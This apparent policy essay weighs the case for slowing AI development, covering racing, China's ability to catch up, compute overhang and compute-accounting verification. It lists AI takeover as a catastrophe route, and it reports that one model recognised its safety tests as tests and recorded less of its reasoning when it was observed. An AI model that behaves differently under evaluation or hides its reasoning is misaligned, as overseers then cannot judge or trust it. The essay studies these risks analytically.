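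The productivity of safety research also determines whether a government could keep a promise to hold the hazard rate below roughly 1 per cent a month while delaying AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any new safety knowledge, so researchers must halve its hazard almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, the task would take 34 months, but the deadline allows only 30.

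The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help align its successors. In one variant where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is 99 per cent even under a fixed rule that gives safety more compute. The 51 per cent figure is therefore useful for comparing policies under one set of assumptions, but is not a forecast.

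### The case against racing

Some arguments against a fast pace don't depend on numbers like Gan's. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the best people in every mental field. They initially accept most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may come soon and could let one country dominate all the others.

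They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

- misaligned AI takes control;
- a person or group uses obedient AI to seize power;
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first;
- many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses;
- people gradually hand over control to AI because competition leaves them little choice.

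These five dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent.

Racing makes catastrophe more likely because a country that races gives up some safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone and 3 if both countries hold back. Suppose a catastrophe has a payoff of 0. If racing alone adds more than a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff falls below 3, and a country does better to hold back when its rival does.

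A country may still do better to race if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this is not certain, and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. They favor encouraging cooperation and perhaps using carefully designed deterrence. Their case is weaker if a country has good evidence that its rival will race regardless.

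In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a toy model that compares the capability frontier, the most capable AI that people have built, with a "safety range", the capabilities that they can develop safely. Danger begins when the frontier moves beyond that range. Safety research extends the range, restraint such as slowing capability work holds back the frontier, and people use risk evaluation to judge how close the two are.

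In Carlsmith's model, slowing down only postpones the danger unless the safety range grows in the meantime. Poor risk evaluation also demands more restraint, because developers who might misjudge the safety range by two steps need to stop two steps early. Risk evaluation is already proving difficult. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

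### Whether rivals would catch up

The most common objection to a slowdown is that the American industry would lose its lead to China, which might take fewer precautions. If so, the size of the lead limits how long a slowdown can last. Gan's 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that a rival would need about a year to catch up if American capabilities stopped advancing.

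If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese developers would need longer than the present gap to catch up, because they would have less to copy and would have to do more of the research themselves. They can now train on the answers of American models, copy methods that already work and benefit from leaked ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies this way.

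ChinaTalk expects limits on American research compute to shrink the US lead over China, though probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models by six months might hardly change the lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. But the delay would not slow capability research inside American companies, so it would do little to reduce the danger from models they use internally.

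The United States also has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Export controls could extend that lead. Chinese developers rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the American restrictions of November 2026 could add six months to the lead. That gain depends on whether the Commerce Department enforces the restrictions.

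These estimates suggest the United States could manage a short slowdown alone, but a 69-month one would need China's agreement. The length of the slowdown matters in Gan's model, where the 12-month limit raises the probability of catastrophe under the best common rule from 6 to 47 per cent.

### Whether unused compute would allow a sudden jump

Another objection is that companies would keep buying chips during a pause, and this "compute overhang" could let them advance much faster once it ends. Under Gan's research rule, a 12-month pause at the beginning gives a company four times as much compute when it resumes. Research that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11 months after the pause, so the pause delays completion by only about five months.

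Safety knowledge gained during the pause would remain useful. Gan also notes that an overhang can reduce the modelled hazard, because the company spends fewer months at each dangerous level of capability. This result depends on the assumption that a fast increase in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Anyone who worries that people could not react to a fast increase in time will reject that assumption.

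It would be better to keep limiting capability research after the pause. With four times as much compute, a company can follow its original schedule a year late using only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. Gan calls this approach "learn-then-replay" because the company first devotes all its compute to safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed.

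In the strictest version, all the spare compute goes to safety, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep both promises. But customers get no service for two years, which no company or government is likely to accept. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose only 4.1 per cent of the value of their services over five years in a milder version with 7.5 months of learning.

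The timing of a slowdown also matters. At full speed in Gan's model, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months. The second half takes only three months but carries three-quarters of the hazard. A pause at the start gives researchers more time before those three months but does not lengthen them. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof therefore prefers limits on research compute that adjust as AI advances, rather than a simple pause.

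### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Slowing capability work could also slow safety research, for two reasons that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss. Researchers need to study strong models because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and strong models can do some of the safety research themselves. If both effects are large enough, a year of delay might produce little extra safety knowledge.

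This objection is stronger against a long halt than against a slower pace. During a slowdown, researchers could still study and use existing models, and new ones would keep arriving. The think tank IFP points out that if AI automates AI research, capabilities might improve much faster than today even under a pacing policy. Safety researchers would then get stronger models sooner than they are used to, but they would have more time to study each one than they would without the policy.

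Delaying safety research until models improve leaves the earlier models less safe. In Gan's allocation model, shifting safety work towards the end, relative to serving customers, makes sense only if better models make safety research more than three times as productive. Even that might not be enough, because safety knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Nobody knows whether stronger models would bring such a large gain. If they did, the best plan might be to slow capability work later, when the models are more useful to safety researchers.

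Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours government preparations for a slowdown, because slowing AI development would otherwise be impossible when needed. But it leaves open whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the drawbacks. Its particular concern is that governments would implement the rules badly.

### Checking that companies have slowed down

Even a well-designed limit achieves little if companies can secretly ignore it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep compute logs recording how many chip-hours each job took, who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the logs would also record the code, the data and any AI agents the jobs started. For finished models, they would record which model ran and how much text it processed.

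The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. It would use people and AI to separate capability research from other uses of compute. Some work for customers would also count as capability research, because companies can train new models on the answers customers receive. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, this adds 2 per cent of all compute to the 64 per cent that capability research uses directly. The company would also have to report idle chips, which it could otherwise use in secret.

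Dean and Larsen doubt that this basic method could verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Their error estimate of about 6 per cent applies only to a stronger version with additional auditing. They worry most that companies would do research on computers not included in the accounts or label capability research as something else. Both can happen without deliberate fraud, for example if managers reward teams for staying under the limit and nobody examines the labels closely.

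An error of six percentage points of all compute matters more when the limit is stricter. Suppose a company promises to cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute but really uses 26 per cent. Under Gan's rule, it would work at 63 per cent of its former pace instead of 55 per cent, which is still a substantial slowdown. If the limit were 5 per cent and the company used 11, its research would be almost 50 per cent faster than the limit allows.

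Misclassified research could also change which policy is best. Gan compares fixed rules across 13 possible versions of how safety research works. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities improves the worst result by 5.9 percentage points in one comparison, while learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't improve it. Auditors would therefore need to examine what each project achieves as well as how much compute it uses.

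Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear accounting rules create loopholes and that badly designed ones can discourage safety measures. For example, if safety tests counted towards a limit on research compute, a company could stay within the limit and still do more capability research by testing less.

An agreement between the United States and China would need stronger evidence, because neither government would trust logs kept by the other's companies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres to check how rival countries use their chips. It is a working paper, published to invite criticism of its assumptions and technical approach, so governments could not rely on such a system yet.

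A complete pause would be easier to check than a partial slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause, which governments could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models. Auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, because both would stop. In Gan's model, however, safety knowledge would then grow only half as fast as at full speed, so the pause would waste much of the time it gained.
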